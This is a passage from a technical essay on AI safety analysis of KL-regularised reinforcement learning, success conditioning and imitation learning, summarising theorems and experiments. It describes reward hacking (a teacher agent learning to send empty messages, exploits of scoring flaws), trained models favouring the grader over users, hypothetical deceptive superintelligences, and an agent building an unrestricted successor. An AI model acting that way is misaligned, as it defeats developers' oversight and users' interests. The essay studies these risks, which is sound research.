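- *K*(*v* ξ(*h*)) is the complexity of one number, the target value multiplied by the probability that the mixture gave to the history *h*. A program that searches for a good policy needs this number to tell when it has found one. Since *v* is adjustable, one can choose a product that is easy to write down. For a history with probability 2^(−1,000,000), a few dozen bits are enough to get within 1% of *V*\*.
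- *d* is a constant for the remaining code, which comprises a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

The proof pairs every program in the imitator's collection with a twin. The twin behaves like the original until *E* has happened, then searches for a policy with expected utility above *v* and follows it. The twin is at most Δ bits longer than the original, where Δ is the whole right-hand side, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until *E* happens, so the data up to then cannot change the ratio of their weights. When *E* happens, the twins together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the same optimising policy. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimiser gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

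This is true whatever the humans are actually like. They might never behave like the optimiser, but the imitator only has data on them from circumstances where *E* had not happened.

More training data hardly helps either. Data can make simple events familiar, so that the events still unprecedented have higher *K*(*E*), but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the fact that "It is now step *T*" is unprecedented when it happens, and some enormous values of *T*, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions. An agent with a lifetime KL budget can imitate the humans, using almost none of the budget, until something simple and new happens, and then use the rest to optimise. Developers of self-driving cars have met a practical version of this problem, since new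 road conditions keep turning up however large the dataset is.

The theorem is a safety problem only if achieving near-optimal reward is bad. Marklund and colleagues formally support that premise for fixed objectives based on outcomes. Under their conditions, a designer would need an impractical amount of information about human preferences to make such an objective safe for a very capable agent. In their comparison, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot rearranges the world to maximise an arbitrary function of its camera images.

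Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes, is a worse limit than KL. Under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is the trusted human rather than an imitator.

### A teacher that says nothing

To test whether something similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had not been further trained to follow instructions, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

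A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget per conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

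The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tends to draw an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used most of them in its first few turns, after which staying silent took few more. It then used some of the rest to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of them moving towards silence and only partly succeeded.

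GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the one with less optimisation, and also found it more complex and less predictable:

| Pair | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

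Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the total divergence budget fixed halved the average divergence per token, but it did not make the teacher's behavior more normal. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who watched only the divergence per token would have thought the longer conversations were safer.

The agent may have been able to stay silent with little KL divergence from the base model because that model overestimated how often people do so. A policy can always follow a pattern at a divergence of 10 nats only if the base model produces the pattern in at least one in *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who is apologising for being a bother. This is a guess about the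 training data, and the 10-nat agent was silent only part of the time, so the comparison is loose. Some of the low divergence may also reflect accurate prediction, because once a teacher has said nothing five times, a sixth silence probably is the most likely next line, even among humans. The small divergence needed to start the silence is more suspicious.

The researchers present the result as support for most of their argument. The theorem relies on a policy being simple because it is optimal, whereas silence earns a high reward but is simple for other reasons. The outcome was also bad rather than catastrophic. The peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. Mixtral is far behind the models of late 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence of how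 those would behave.

### From a KL budget to exact conditioning

The theorem and the experiment both concern agents that maximise reward within a KL budget, which permits more than exact conditioning does. Such an agent can use its whole budget to make the imitator's most rewarding unusual behaviour more likely, whereas a conditioned policy has to keep the imitator's successes in their original proportions.

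Suppose Δ is 20 bits, so after the new event the twins have about one millionth of the imitator's weight. A budget of 13.9 nats lets the agent switch completely to the optimising policy. Suppose the agent instead conditions on a goal that the optimiser always reaches and the imitator reaches by ordinary human means one time in ten. The optimiser accounts for about one in 100,000 of the successes. If ordinary means work only one time in a million, the optimiser accounts for about half. Exact conditioning therefore removes most of the danger for moderate targets, but it loses this advantage when the chance of ordinary success is as small as the twins' relative weight.

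Twenty bits is probably much too low. It is less than three characters of ordinary text, and the twin's extra code has to recognise an event and run a search. If that took 100 characters at 8 bits each, Δ would be 800 bits, or about 555 nats. No experiment with a budget of 10 or 20 nats comes near this, and nobody would condition on an event with probability 2^(−800). But the theorem concerns a lifetime budget, and an agent that remembers earlier conversations and may use 10 nats in each would have 555 nats after 56 of them. A trained network may also already have most of the abilities the extra code would provide, in which case a few words could be enough to activate them. The proofs show that more data can increase the number of nats needed only extremely slowly, but they don't show that this number is small.

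The other doubt is that real networks used as imitators, unlike Solomonoff induction, may not stay uncertain in new situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to copy experts at tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. Each network predicted an average action and a spread around it. The spread should have grown away from the experts' paths, where the network had no data, but it shrank almost to zero.

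For a given departure from the average action, the main term of the KL penalty is inversely proportional to the square of the spread, so a spread ten times too small makes the penalty a hundred times too large. An agent tied to such an imitator can't switch to a new policy in a new situation without a large penalty, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts. That doesn't make the agent safe, because the penalty keeps it close to a confident guess that no data supports. Rudner and colleagues found that learning improved with an imitator whose uncertainty grows away from the data, but this change also brings the imitator closer to the open-minded one in the theorem. Their networks controlled simulated robots, so it is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The silent teacher is some evidence that an agent tied to a language model can still adopt simple, odd behaviour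 without a large penalty.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human to choose with the remaining probability.

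Suppose two models of the writer from earlier are plausible. In one, the writer redrafts with probability 0.9 and copies with probability 0.1. In the other, the writer always redrafts. The imitator redrafts with probability 0.9, asks for help with probability 0.1, and never copies on its own. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and copy some of the time.

As long as the true human policy is in the plausible set, the imitator, when acting unaided, is never more likely than the human to take any given action, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. In the example with the table, the risk used in the catastrophe bound is again at most 10⁻¹² for runs in which the imitator never asks.

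A parameter α sets how improbable a model can be and still count as plausible. The chance that the true policy ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α divided by its starting weight, so α has to be well below a weight that the builder can only guess. A smaller α keeps more models in the set and produces more questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer over time, but their limit is extremely loose. They tested the imitator on an invented travel agency where three fussy clients want restaurant recommendations and quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. If all of the roughly half a million models start with equal weight, the proved limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. In the experiment, the imitator asked roughly 487 questions in 32,768 steps, or on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit in any of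 20 runs.

The guarantee for rare harms over a whole lifetime, including the steps where the human helps, is much weaker than the one for unaided runs. As a harm becomes rarer under the human, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls only like a power of a logarithm. The proofs also assume that the builder's collection of models includes the human's exact policy, which is unrealistic for a real person.

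The full version for computable human behaviour requires far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. One could approximate the plausible set with several separately trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

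Very rare targets pose a more basic difficulty. In an online discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it too. The first commenter disagreed, arguing that a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognising any of the steps as things they might do.

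The objection applies fully to success conditioning. If people achieve something once in a million attempts, some plausible model of them probably assigns the successful behaviour zero probability. The cautious imitator then never produces it unaided, so *p* is zero and there are no successes to condition on. Even if every model assigns it some probability, the minimum may be far below the human rate, and a lower *p* loosens the bound again. Cohen and colleagues accept a milder form of this drawback and hope for performance somewhat above human level, without catastrophe.

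### Caution about novelty

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the learned imitator and instead uses the humans, or other trusted policies, as *mentors* who can take over from the agent. The agent maximises expected reward with no KL limit. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its starting assumptions allow for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

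The safety proof uses the same kind of construction as the theorem about imitators, but for the opposite purpose. For any simple event *E* that has never happened, some short program describes a world that is normal until *E* and then gives a reward of −*L* forever. No data can rule that world out before *E* happens. If the agent assigns that world probability *x* once *E* has happened, the expected value is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*x*, so a mentor takes over whenever *x* is at least 2/(*L* + 1). At *x* = 2^(−20), this requires an *L* of about two million. If *L* is large enough for the complexity of *E*, the optimising part of the agent is never the first to bring *E* about.

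So the same simple new event that gives a KL-limited agent its opportunity makes this agent hand over control. The required *L* doubles with each additional bit of complexity, and the proved limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to *L*. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They hope that existing machine-learning methods can approximate it, citing evidence that neural networks also favour simple explanations. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the restriction, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

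The agent doesn't distinguish between good and bad novelty. If an outcome takes more skill than any mentor has and is simple to describe, the agent can't be the first to achieve it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if someone can first establish that those mentors are safe.

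## The view that the reference should be raised in steps

A builder could also raise the reference in steps. At each step, the builder conditions the current reference on results slightly better than usual, retrains it on those results, and uses the retrained policy as the new reference. No single step is extreme, but after enough of them the policy may routinely do things that the first reference almost never did.

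Sam Marks, who wrote *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, suggested raising the reference gradually in a comment on Jermyn's post about quantilizers. Jermyn feared that asking for the work of an extraordinary biologist might produce a deceptive AI. Marks proposed asking for the work of a pretty good one, and letting the model's learned standard for "pretty good" drift upwards as it trained on its own work. Marks did not know whether this would be safer.

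Marks calls the technique *online generative modelling*. The model first learns to imitate people doing a task, then does the task while conditioned on a high score, and the builder adds its attempts to the training data. In the version Marks favoured, the builder always asks for the same percentile of the recorded scores, so the target rises as the scores improve. Marks compares this to an artist who starts by imitating great artists, later imitates a mixture of the great artists' work and their own, and ends up with a new style.

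The scores have to come from outside the model, because the improvement comes from real results and from selecting among them. A commenter on *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* pointed out that a model that made up whole runs, including their scores, and trained on all of them would not change on average.

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn replied that raising the reference gradually might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating an AI, and seemed better than asking for a superhuman model directly. But Jermyn didn't find this very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous misaligned model.

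### Six small steps and one large one

Suppose the builder keeps the best tenth of the outputs in each round, and the model learns each new distribution exactly. Two rounds leave the best hundredth of the original outputs, and six leave the best millionth. Conditioning on a set and then on a smaller set inside it gives the same distribution as conditioning on the smaller set directly, so the sixth policy is the same as one conditioned on the best millionth in a single step.

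The table tracks a disaster that the original reference causes once in a million runs, in the worst case, where the disaster always scores near the top.

| Round | Fraction of the original kept | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Disaster rate | Chance of a disaster among 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 2.3 | 2.3 | 10⁻⁵ | 1% |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 2.3 | 4.6 | 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
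| 3 | 10⁻³ | 2.3 | 6.9 | 10⁻³ | 63% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.01 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 | 11.5 | 0.1 | practically 100% |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 | 13.8 | 1 | 100% |

A builder who compares each policy only with the previous one measures 2.3 nats every round and can prove that the risk has grown at most tenfold in that round. But by round six, the guarantee relative to the original reference no longer holds.

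Raising the reference in steps takes far less sampling. Collecting 1,000 outputs from the best millionth by brute force takes about a billion draws. Collecting 1,000 from the best tenth takes 10,000, so six rounds take 60,000. Sampling then no longer sets a practical limit on filtering, and a builder with a modest budget could reach behaviour with an original probability of 10⁻³⁰ in thirty rounds. The method works only if the scores are graded, because a pass/fail test can't pick out the best tenth of a set of failures.

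The saving also depends on the model generalising correctly from 1,000 examples to the rest of the best tenth. If each round of training makes some behaviour twice as likely as exact conditioning would, six rounds make it 64 times as likely.

Raising the reference in steps is safer because the builder can look at the outputs between rounds. Someone who reads 1,000 outputs per round would probably come across the disaster in round three or four, when it makes up at most 1% of them. The builder could then stop, or take the disasters out of the training data. After a single jump, the first output would be a disaster. Checking between rounds helps only if the reader can recognise the disaster and the output does no irreversible damage before anyone reads it.

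The builder can also test an intermediate policy to get a tighter bound on its disaster rate. Suppose the policy from round three runs through a million simulations without a disaster. Its disaster rate is then very probably below 3 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the bound inherited from the original reference was 10⁻³. Three more rounds can multiply the risk by at most a thousand, so the final policy's disaster rate is very probably below 0.3%. The inherited bound would have risen to 100%, which guarantees nothing.

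Running the same million simulations on the final policy would give an even lower limit. But earlier tests are less dangerous, and a weaker policy is less likely to recognise a test and behave well only because of it.

### How fast a lucky exploit spreads

Marks argued that a bad new strategy would spread slowly enough for people to notice it, even if it scored very well. A commenter objected that the model learns how its environment works, so in principle it could switch completely to an exploit after seeing it succeed once.

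Marks answered with the example of an agent that remembers its last 10,000 attempts and aims for the top 5% of their scores. By chance, one attempt exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets a far higher score than all the others. The top 5% contains 500 attempts, and 499 of them don't use the exploit. A model that always used the exploit when asked for a top-5% score would predict those 499 very badly, so training should make the exploit only slightly more likely.

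The commenter replied that a single enormous score would change the model's estimate of which scores are possible, and therefore its estimate of a top-5% score. Marks pointed out that a separate procedure computes the target from the stored attempts, so the model's estimates do not affect it.

Marks seems right about the first update, but "slowly" may mean only a few rounds. Suppose the exploit always scores in the top 5%, the model fits its data exactly, and the agent replaces all 10,000 stored attempts between updates. After the first update, the agent uses the exploit in 1 of every 500 attempts, so the next 10,000 contain about 20 exploits, which make up 4% of the top 500. The following batch contains about 400, or 80% of its top 500, and after one more round the agent uses only the exploit. People would have about three rounds in which they could still see honest attempts among the successes.

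The commenter also worried about an agent that aims for one particular score. An honest strategy might score too high or too low, but an agent with full control over the scoring could hit the target every time. Marks expected such a model to imitate whatever behaviour typically goes with the score, without planning how to reach it. On that view, the danger comes later, once many of the recorded attempts with that score involve bad behaviour.

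As a safeguard, *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human attempts. In the best-tenth scheme with exact learning, this slows the climb but doesn't stop it. If the other half comes from the latest round, the most heavily selected behaviour becomes about five times as common per round instead of ten. Six rounds reach the best one in 35,000, and the ninth passes one in a million. Human feedback may help more. If the first attempts at deception are hesitant, people can mark them down before deception becomes normal for the model.

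Hubinger and colleagues object to a related shortcut, in which the user puts each output into the prompt for the next. The predictor must then account for all of these improbable results. Suppose each new result has a one-in-ten chance of coming about honestly, given the earlier ones, and the predictor assigns a probability of one in ten thousand that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and would fake them all. After four results, the honest and deceptive explanations are equally likely.

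Retraining on the outputs with accurate labels avoids this problem, because the record then shows that a model wrote them, which leaves nothing unexplained. But the builder trusted the predictor because it imitated people, and each round of retraining makes it imitate people less and earlier versions of itself more.

### Where repeated conditioning ends

The best-tenth scheme raises the threshold for success in every round. A builder can also keep the success event fixed and condition on it repeatedly. For a text generator, the second round changes nothing, because every output already succeeds after the first. When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, some successes are lucky, so each further round shifts probability towards the actions that succeed more reliably.

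Russo proved that one exact round never lowers the success rate. Brun and Sun follow the process to its limit, which is the best policy available among the actions that the original reference ever takes. After *k* rounds, an action's probability is its original probability multiplied by all its success chances so far and divided by all the average success chances so far:

$$\pi_k(a) = \pi_0(a)\,\frac{Q_0(a)\,Q_1(a)\cdots Q_{k-1}(a)}{V_0\,V_1\cdots V_{k-1}}.$$

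The success chances never fall and can't exceed 1, so they converge. If some available action stayed better than average by a fixed proportion, its probability would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. So in the limit, no available action is better than average.

For a single decision, Brun and Sun also limit the number of rounds. Let *D* be the original probability of the best actions, *E* the ratio of their expected reward to that of the next best, and ε the shortfall that the builder will accept. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then it is enough to have

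$$k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\ln E}\,\ln\frac{1-D}{D\,\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the reference takes the best action once in a million times, the action is worth twice as much as the next best, and the builder accepts a shortfall of 0.01. The right-hand side is ln(10⁸)/ln 2, or 26.6, so 27 rounds are enough. (An alternative limit, ln(1/*D*)/ε, doesn't involve *E* and is useful when the second-best action is nearly as good. Here it gives 1,382 rounds.)

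For example, if the best action always succeeds and every other action succeeds half the time, each round doubles the odds of the best action against the rest.

| Rounds | Probability of the best action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.516 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.756 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.986 |
| 27 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

Success is never rare in this example. The reference succeeds half the time, so no round can more than double the probability of any action. The catastrophe bound for a single round therefore looks reassuring, but after 27 rounds the best action is almost a million times as likely as it was at the start. If that action also does serious harm that the success event doesn't account for, the final policy does this harm nearly every time.

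The change is also very uneven. A builder who inspected the policy after ten rounds would find it had barely changed, but ten rounds later it would be taking the formerly one-in-a-million action half the time. Inspection works only if someone looks often enough to catch the few rounds when the new behaviour is visible but not yet dominant.

Progress is slow when the actions are nearly equal. With Russo's two slot machines, the policy plays the better one nine times in ten only after 110 rounds. For long sequences of decisions in which later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun prove only that the number of rounds grows at most like a power of 1/ε. The exponent is about 161 if each step reduces the value of later rewards by 10% and the best first action is worth as little as 0.1 in some situation. They stress that this is a worst-case limit and that success conditioning may converge much faster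 in typical cases.

All of this assumes exact updates. With sampled updates, the best action has to be drawn before any round can reinforce it, and 100,000 draws from the original reference would miss a one-in-a-million action nine times out of ten. If they do, copying only the sampled successes would eliminate the action permanently unless the model happened to keep some probability on it. Brun and Sun leave for future work the question of how many samples a practical version needs.

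They see the slowness as partly an advantage, because it avoids drastic changes, and they note that the method can't produce actions the reference never took. That limit means little for a language model, which gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. With exact updates and unlimited rounds, the result is the plain maximiser that conditioning was supposed to replace, and the reference affects only how long the process takes and how the policy chooses between equally good actions.

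### Training that stays close to the base model

Developers already train language models in many small rounds. The model answers questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and each update makes the better answers more likely. This is called *on-policy* training because the answers come from the current version of the model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on fixed example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used only a pass-or-fail reward, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on unrelated existing skills.

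At the same performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept their old skills much better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses on other tasks. The KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the trained model had forgotten.

To study this more closely, they used a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit that was odd or even to match, so several answers were equally correct. Suppose the base network sees a 4 and gives 60% to "3", 30% to "4" and 10% to "6". The closest policy that is always right answers "4" 75% of the time and "6" the other 25%, whereas example labels might teach it to answer "0" every time. A simple curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this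 setting and 71% in the language-model experiments.

One of the on-policy methods sampled answers from the current model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones, which is success conditioning in small steps. It kept old skills about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method that also learns from wrong answers. Two methods that used fixed data kept them less well, and one of those also learned from wrong answers, so the advantage seems to come from training on the model's own outputs. When Shenfeld and colleagues worked out the closest always-correct policy for the digit task and fine-tuned the network on its answers, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

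They also prove, for a simplified class of policies, that on-policy training with a pass/fail reward converges to the successful policy closest to the starting point in KL. If the class is broad enough, this closest policy is the conditioned policy. So ordinary training has some tendency to preserve the reference's mix of successes, even without an added penalty. This supports the view that training favors unsurprising solutions, but the closest successful policy still makes each success 1/*p* times as likely as before.

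Forgetting is also a poor guide to new dangers, because a model can keep all its old skills while acquiring a habit that the base model practically never showed. The KL divergence that best predicted forgetting averages over what the *base* model does, the opposite direction from the one used so far. If a policy spends half its time on a behaviour with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ and otherwise acts normally, its divergence in the direction that predicts forgetting is only 0.69 nats, and would be the same however rare the behaviour had been. In the other direction, it is 9.7 nats.

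### KL penalties in current training

How well an explicit KL penalty works depends on details that are easy to get wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) explains that nobody can compute the divergence over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from samples. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it directly to the loss, and the choice changes what the model learns.

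The simplest estimate, the average log ratio, gives the correct gradient when it is subtracted from the reward. If it is put into the loss instead, its gradient averages out to zero, so the penalty doesn't pull the model back towards the reference. In experiments on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Shah and colleagues found that putting the estimate into the loss made training unstable. Subtracting it from the reward also led to better results, both on the mathematics that the models had trained on and on other tasks.

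The GRPO training method uses a different estimate and puts it into the loss. Training was stable, but the gradient is again not the intended one. Shah and colleagues derive a formula for it that matches, at each token, the gradient of the KL divergence averaged over the reference, the same direction of KL that predicts forgetting. The penalty therefore mostly discourages the model from abandoning what the reference often did, and discourages rare behaviour much less than developers may assume.

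*DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, which is the stepwise proposal in practice. If the model moves 2.3 nats between replacements, six such moves can add up to the 13.8 nats in the earlier table, although the penalty is never based on a distance of more than 2.3 nats.

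### Whether training reaches beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, counting a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given many. This suggested that training had made the models favor solutions the base model could already find, and lose some of the rarer ones.

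If a base model solves each problem in a set with probability 0.01 per attempt, it solves 92% of them within 256 attempts. A trained model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 70% regardless of the number of attempts.

*ProRL* reports the opposite result for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after unusually long training. On many tasks, the base model found no correct solution however many samples the researchers drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. *ProRL* concludes that the trained model had discovered new kinds of solution.

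These findings conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives every text some probability, so "beyond the base model" can only mean too rare to appear in the samples, and 256 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%. Repeated conditioning can raise a far lower rate to near-certainty, as it did for the one-in-a-million action, but only if a first success occurs during training. That might happen after a great many attempts, or because practice on easier problems has made the right kind of solution more common. Short training would then mostly reinforce what the base model already does often, while long training could also make very rare successes common.

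The *ProRL* result would matter for safety even if the base model already had a minute probability of producing every solution. It implies that ordinary training can multiply the probability of a rewarded behaviour by a very large factor, and nothing in the method restricts this to behaviour the developers would like.

### What spreads over a long training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what a long run of small steps does to a model's motives. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took copies of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each copy that the grader of its work wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Copies from later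 in the run followed the grader's wishes more often.

This is close to what Jermyn feared, though a model that sides with the grader is far from dangerously misaligned, and safety training might have changed the result. But a builder who had approved an early copy would have been wrong to assume that later copies had the same priorities, even though they developed from it through many small updates in the same run.

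*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that if the amount of computation stays fixed while the training tasks become more varied, training increasingly favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as trying to please whatever assigns the reward.

Brun and Sun's product formula gives a rough idea of why. Suppose training has 100 rounds, each on a different task. A trick that doubles the chance of success on one task contributes a factor of about two over the whole run. A general habit of working out what the grader wants might improve the chance of success by only 5% on each task, but over 100 rounds this compounds to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A developer who inspected any single round would see a much larger effect from the trick than from the habit.

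## Which routes to success take over as the target gets rarer

The four views differ on what produces a very rare success. Hubinger and colleagues expect a strange cause, while Kwa expects an ordinary one. Both claims are about *routes*, the ways success can be caused, such as skill, luck, a flaw in the test or a harmful act. Conditioning on any one target keeps the routes to it in their original proportions. But a stricter target has different proportions even before conditioning, and these can change very quickly as the builder raises the target.

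### A test with a flaw

Suppose a test scores each output by skill, and the scores follow a normal curve. The builder accepts anything above a threshold, which we can measure in standard deviations above the average. The test also has a bug that passes an output with probability 10⁻⁶, whatever its quality. Ignoring the tiny chance that an output passes both ways at once, the flaw's share of all passes at threshold *t* is

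$$\frac{10^{-6}}{P(\text{skill} > t) + 10^{-6}}.$$

| Threshold | Chance of passing by skill | Base success rate *p* | Flaw's share of passes | Average skill of outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.004% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 0.07% | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 4.10 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 78% | 1.16 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 0.01 |

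The flaw is equally common in every row, but it accounts for a growing share of passes because skilled passes become rarer while flawed ones don't. The average skill of the passing outputs peaks at 4.12, when the threshold is also about 4.12 and the flaw accounts for 5% of passes. Raising the threshold further, to 6, yields work of only average quality.

The usual gauge, the conditioned policy's KL divergence from the reference, doesn't show that the flaw is taking over. It equals ln(1/*p*), which rises only from 13.6 to 13.8 nats between thresholds 5 and 6 because *p* can't fall below the flaw's own probability. With skill alone, it would have reached 20.7 nats at threshold 6. If we count every use of the flaw as a catastrophe, the catastrophe bound equals the flaw's share of successes, because every output that triggers the flaw also succeeds.

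### The least unlikely way

*Variational formulation of the Fokker-Planck equation with decay* (2011) quotes a general principle of large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely events: "any large deviation is done in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways". *Microscopic and macroscopic perspectives on stationary nonequilibrium states* (2019) applies the same principle in physics.

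In the formal version, each possible result *x* has a cost *I*(*x*), which is zero for typical results and larger for less likely ones. For a system with *n* parts, such as *n* coin tosses, the probability of an event *A* is roughly

$$P(A) \approx e^{-n \min_{x \in A} I(x)}.$$

More exactly, the logarithm of the probability divided by *n* approaches minus the lowest decay rate of any outcome in *A*, subject to technical conditions at the edges of *A*. For a fair coin, the rate is 0.020 per toss for 60% heads and 0.082 for 70%. So if someone reports at least 600 heads in a thousand tosses, the number was almost certainly 600 or slightly more. A result of 700 or more would also fit the report, but it is less likely by a factor of about *e*⁶².

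According to *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences* (2025), if several hidden causes lead to the same observation, the least improbable of them determines the observation's probability. Here the observation is a pass, and the causes are skill and the flaw.

*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) notes that, for a normal curve, a deviation of *a* has a negative log-probability of about *a*²/2. The negative log-probability of passing by skill is therefore about *t*²/2 nats at threshold *t*, while that of passing through the flaw is ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, at every threshold. The two are equal at a threshold of about 5.3, but the true crossover is 4.75, because *t*²/2 leaves out a smaller term that can be ignored only in the limit. With exact values, the odds between two routes are *e* raised to the difference. At threshold 6, the value for skill is 20.7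 nats, which is 6.9 more than for the flaw, so the odds favor the flaw by about a thousand to one.

As the target gets harder, the route whose probability falls most slowly eventually accounts for most successes. The principle doesn't imply that this route is a bad one. It also considers only the single most likely route, whereas in practice the probabilities of many routes can add up. A thousand unrelated flaws with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each would produce as many passes as the one flaw in the table, and they would be much harder to find and fix.

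### Changing the flaw or the tail

Without the flaw, conditioning stays benign at every threshold. At a threshold of 6 standard deviations, *p* is about 10⁻⁹, so the catastrophe bound is useless, but all the output is still excellent.

If the builder makes the flaw a thousand times rarer, so that it passes one output in a billion, the crossover rises only from 4.75 to 6.0 standard deviations and the best threshold only from 4.1 to 5.4.

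A weaker flaw might still occur one time in a million but add only 2 points to the score. It would account for 0.5% of passing outputs at threshold 5, 3% at 6 and 61% at 8. The flaw still takes over eventually, but an output with the flaw needs a skill of at least 6 to pass at 8. The most likely way to reach an extreme score is then a combination of the flaw and great skill, which many builders would gladly accept.

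The shape of the skill distribution matters even more. The next table gives the share of the original flaw for three distributions that agree at threshold 3 but have different tails above it. The first is a normal curve, the second has an exponential tail that falls by a factor of *e* per point, and the third has a power-law tail that falls as the inverse cube of the threshold.

| Threshold | Normal tail | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
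|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
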